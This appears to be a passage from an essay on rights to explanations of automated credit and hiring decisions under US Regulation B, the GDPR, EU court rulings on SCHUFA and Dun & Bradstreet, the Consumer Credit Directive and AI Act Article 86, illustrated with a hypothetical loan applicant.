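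Lenders may choose how to rank the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. The two methods can rank her reasons differently. The nearest group above 0.5 is people with a default and no recent move, who score 0.6. She differs from them only in having moved, so the first method makes the move her main reason. If past borrowers stand in for all applicants and the bank uses SHAP to divide her score, the default gets −0.375 and the move −0.215, so the second method ranks the default first. The bank can list both reasons when there are only two features, but with 43 features its choice of method could determine which reasons she sees.

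The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on complex models in 2022 and 2023. It stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. It told lenders not to pick the closest item on the official sample form if that item didn't reflect the real reason.

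The Bureau has since reversed much of its policy, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. That notice did not amend Regulation B, so lenders who use complex models must still give specific, accurate reasons, whether or not they can rely on the Bureau's earlier guidance on how to do so.

### European rights that depend on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

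Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation explicitly mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

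They also argued about what "solely" meant. Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency and leave the final decision to their own staff. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but treated the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

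The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision.

The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A loan officer who approved only 2 of every 100 applicants with scores below the cut-off would clearly be drawing strongly on the scores. This would be less clear if he approved 40 of them after reading their files. An applicant who saw only her own refusal could not tell which kind of officer had decided her application.

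#### What the explanation must contain

The Court considered what the explanation must contain in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, did not give her enough information to understand it.

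The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

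This standard would serve the loan applicant well. The bank could tell her that she would have scored 0.6 without the recent move and 0.8 without the default, and that either score would have been enough. It could not just send her the formula, but a table of its four scores with her row marked would probably be acceptable. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, the bank would have to choose which changes to report, and it could not give a simplified account that misdescribed what the network had done.

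The judgment also makes it harder for a company to explain only how its system works on average. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required only the overall weights of the factors, while the Advocate General in *SCHUFA* wanted companies to give the reasons for the individual result too. Overall weights could mislead the loan applicant, because a recent move lowers the score by an average of 0.16 across the bank's 1,000 past borrowers but lowered hers by 0.4.

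#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

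This arrangement would be hard to apply to human deciders. A judge can read a confidential formula in her office and work out how it affects an applicant's score. She can also question a loan officer in private, but she would hear only his account of his reasons.

#### Whether Article 22 has changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI legislation in July 2026, but it left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged and states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. The bill would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, but would keep the right to human intervention. It needs the approval of the Parliament and the Council to become law.

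### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. In 2014, under the law before the GDPR, the same court had allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring method secret.

According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants had already received tables of the scores SCHUFA had passed on in the previous twelve months, with the probability that they would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had turned the data into scores. According to the judgments, SCHUFA compares a person with statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past, so her score depends on her reference class. The data include past defaults and the number of addresses a person has used, much like the data the loan model uses.

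SCHUFA won all four appeals. n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the cases went back to Dresden for a new hearing. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, called the result a decision in favour of the data collectors and explained that the right to details depends on whether a company based its decision about a contract mainly on the score. The Dresden court must now check this for each score.

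The full reasons, published within days, were less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Where a lender's decision really depended on a score, SCHUFA must disclose the rating it gave to each category of data and the relative weight of those ratings. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. But they found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague and told the claimants to rewrite those parts.

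A risk rating for each type of data would not be enough for the loan applicant. She might learn that her default was rated high risk and her move moderate risk, but not that a move counts four times as much against someone with a default as against someone without one. An explanation of how the bank weighs the two facts would have to include this difference, because the formula has no single weight for a move.

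The judges also doubted whether people have a right to an explanation of their "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Lenders don't receive this score, so they can't draw strongly on it. Someone who wanted to understand her credit record before applying for a loan might therefore have to wait until a lender had turned her down. The lawyer Beata Hubrig titled her critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), or "Transparency only once it hurts".

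Hubrig argues that the judgments are still relevant even though SCHUFA is already replacing its old model. The new model is a points score with 12 criteria, including how long someone has lived at their current address, and consumers can look up their own points. It is much closer to the readable models that Rudin recommends. But SCHUFA chose to make this change, and the judgments will still matter for other agencies and for any future model that is harder to read.

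### The new right for borrowers

EU countries had to start applying a new Consumer Credit Directive on 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

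Górski points out that this right is easier to establish than the one in the GDPR, because the processing only has to be "involved". A borrower doesn't have to show that an officer drew strongly on a score. The lender that refused her owes her the explanation, even if an outside agency produced the score. However, the lender may not know how the agency's model works and will have to find out.

The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The loan applicant could ask why a house move counts as an economic circumstance. In the bank's statistics, the move helps to predict repayment, but she could argue that her income and rent are more direct evidence of whether she will repay. An accurate account of how the formula used her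 move would not be enough, because she would be challenging the rule itself.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, contains a further right to explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

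This right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Parliament and Council postponed most duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, but did not amend Article 86. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes this as a gap, because the postponed duties include keeping the logs and technical documents that could support an explanation. A company may therefore have to explain a decision before it has to keep the records needed to check the explanation.

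It isn't clear how many people can use the right yet. The EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company might argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems in use before that date unless their design changes significantly later, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. If courts read these provisions literally, Article 86 will give people very little before the end of 2027, and a company that never significantly redesigns an older system could avoid it for longer.

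Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, but Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that borrowers have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. The bank's formula might also be too simple to qualify as an AI system, since the Commission's guidelines exclude some basic statistical predictions.

Article 86 will probably matter more to job candidates. An employer that rejects someone based on a high-risk screening program has to explain the program's role and the main elements of its own decision. If a recruiter had read the same application without a program, the employer would usually owe no explanation. The use of AI would therefore entitle the candidate to an explanation of the human part of the decision too.

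### Explanation or justification

Several of these laws require an explanation without defining it closely. Górski fears that companies will respond with technical output that meets the wording of the law but is no use to customers, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". In experiments Górski describes, lawyers saw passages in which a program had marked the words that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the marked words.

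Górski therefore wants courts to read the right to explanation as including a legal justification, like the one people expect from a judge. Górski finds support in the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. European data protection authorities have also endorsed guidance that companies should explain which categories of data they use and why they consider them relevant.

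Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a Polish judge who consults an expert witness. The judge may disagree with the expert but rarely does. A judge who agrees must still explain why the opinion is convincing, rather than just write that the expert has decided the case. By the same standard, a bank could not just tell the applicant "the agency gave you 0.2", but would have to explain why people with a default and a recent move are a bad risk and why it is reasonable to treat her as one of them.

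Requiring a justification is sensible, because it would give the applicant something to argue with. But a sound justification can still hide what caused a decision, such as an officer's dislike of an accent. In *CK*, the Court of Justice asked for the principles actually applied, which rules out a justification invented afterwards.

Despite its title, Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* proposes keeping technical explanations and adding a justification to them. The bank's staff would use methods such as LIME or counterfactual explanations to find out what the model had done, and then explain in ordinary language why that was acceptable. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft these justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. Somebody would still have to check each draft against the model that made the decision, because language models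 easily produce plausible accounts of decisions.

### Where the decider makes a difference

The loan applicant's rights depend on how the bank reached its decision, though less in the United States than in the EU.

| How the bank decides | United States | EU: GDPR | EU: Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer reads a paper file | Specific principal reasons | A copy of her data, but no explanation of the decision | No right to an explanation under Article 18(8) |
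| An officer decides after seeing a score | Specific principal reasons | An explanation of the score, if he draws strongly on it | An explanation and a review |
| Software refuses everyone under 0.5 | Specific principal reasons | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention | An explanation and a review |

The American rules in the table are close to the equal treatment that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. A lender's duty depends on the kind of decision, and the lender must meet it in whatever way suits the decider, human or machine. In the EU, the complaint of a double standard is largely right for credit and hiring, because automation triggers duties that a human decision does not. The reverse is true in some other areas. A national authority that must give reasons for its decisions can't avoid that duty by using software, and a jury may convict without giving any reasons.

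European law does give the applicant some access to the reasoning behind a human decision. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's written comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. If the loan officer kept notes about the applicant in her file, the applicant could probably ask for a copy. But the GDPR does not require him to write any, and an officer who knows that applicants can read his notes may write less.

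The European rules could also give a bank a reason to stop scoring applicants with a model. If it told its officers to rely on their own judgement instead, it would have to explain less to refused applicants, even if the officers were less consistent than the model and considered things that never appeared in the file.
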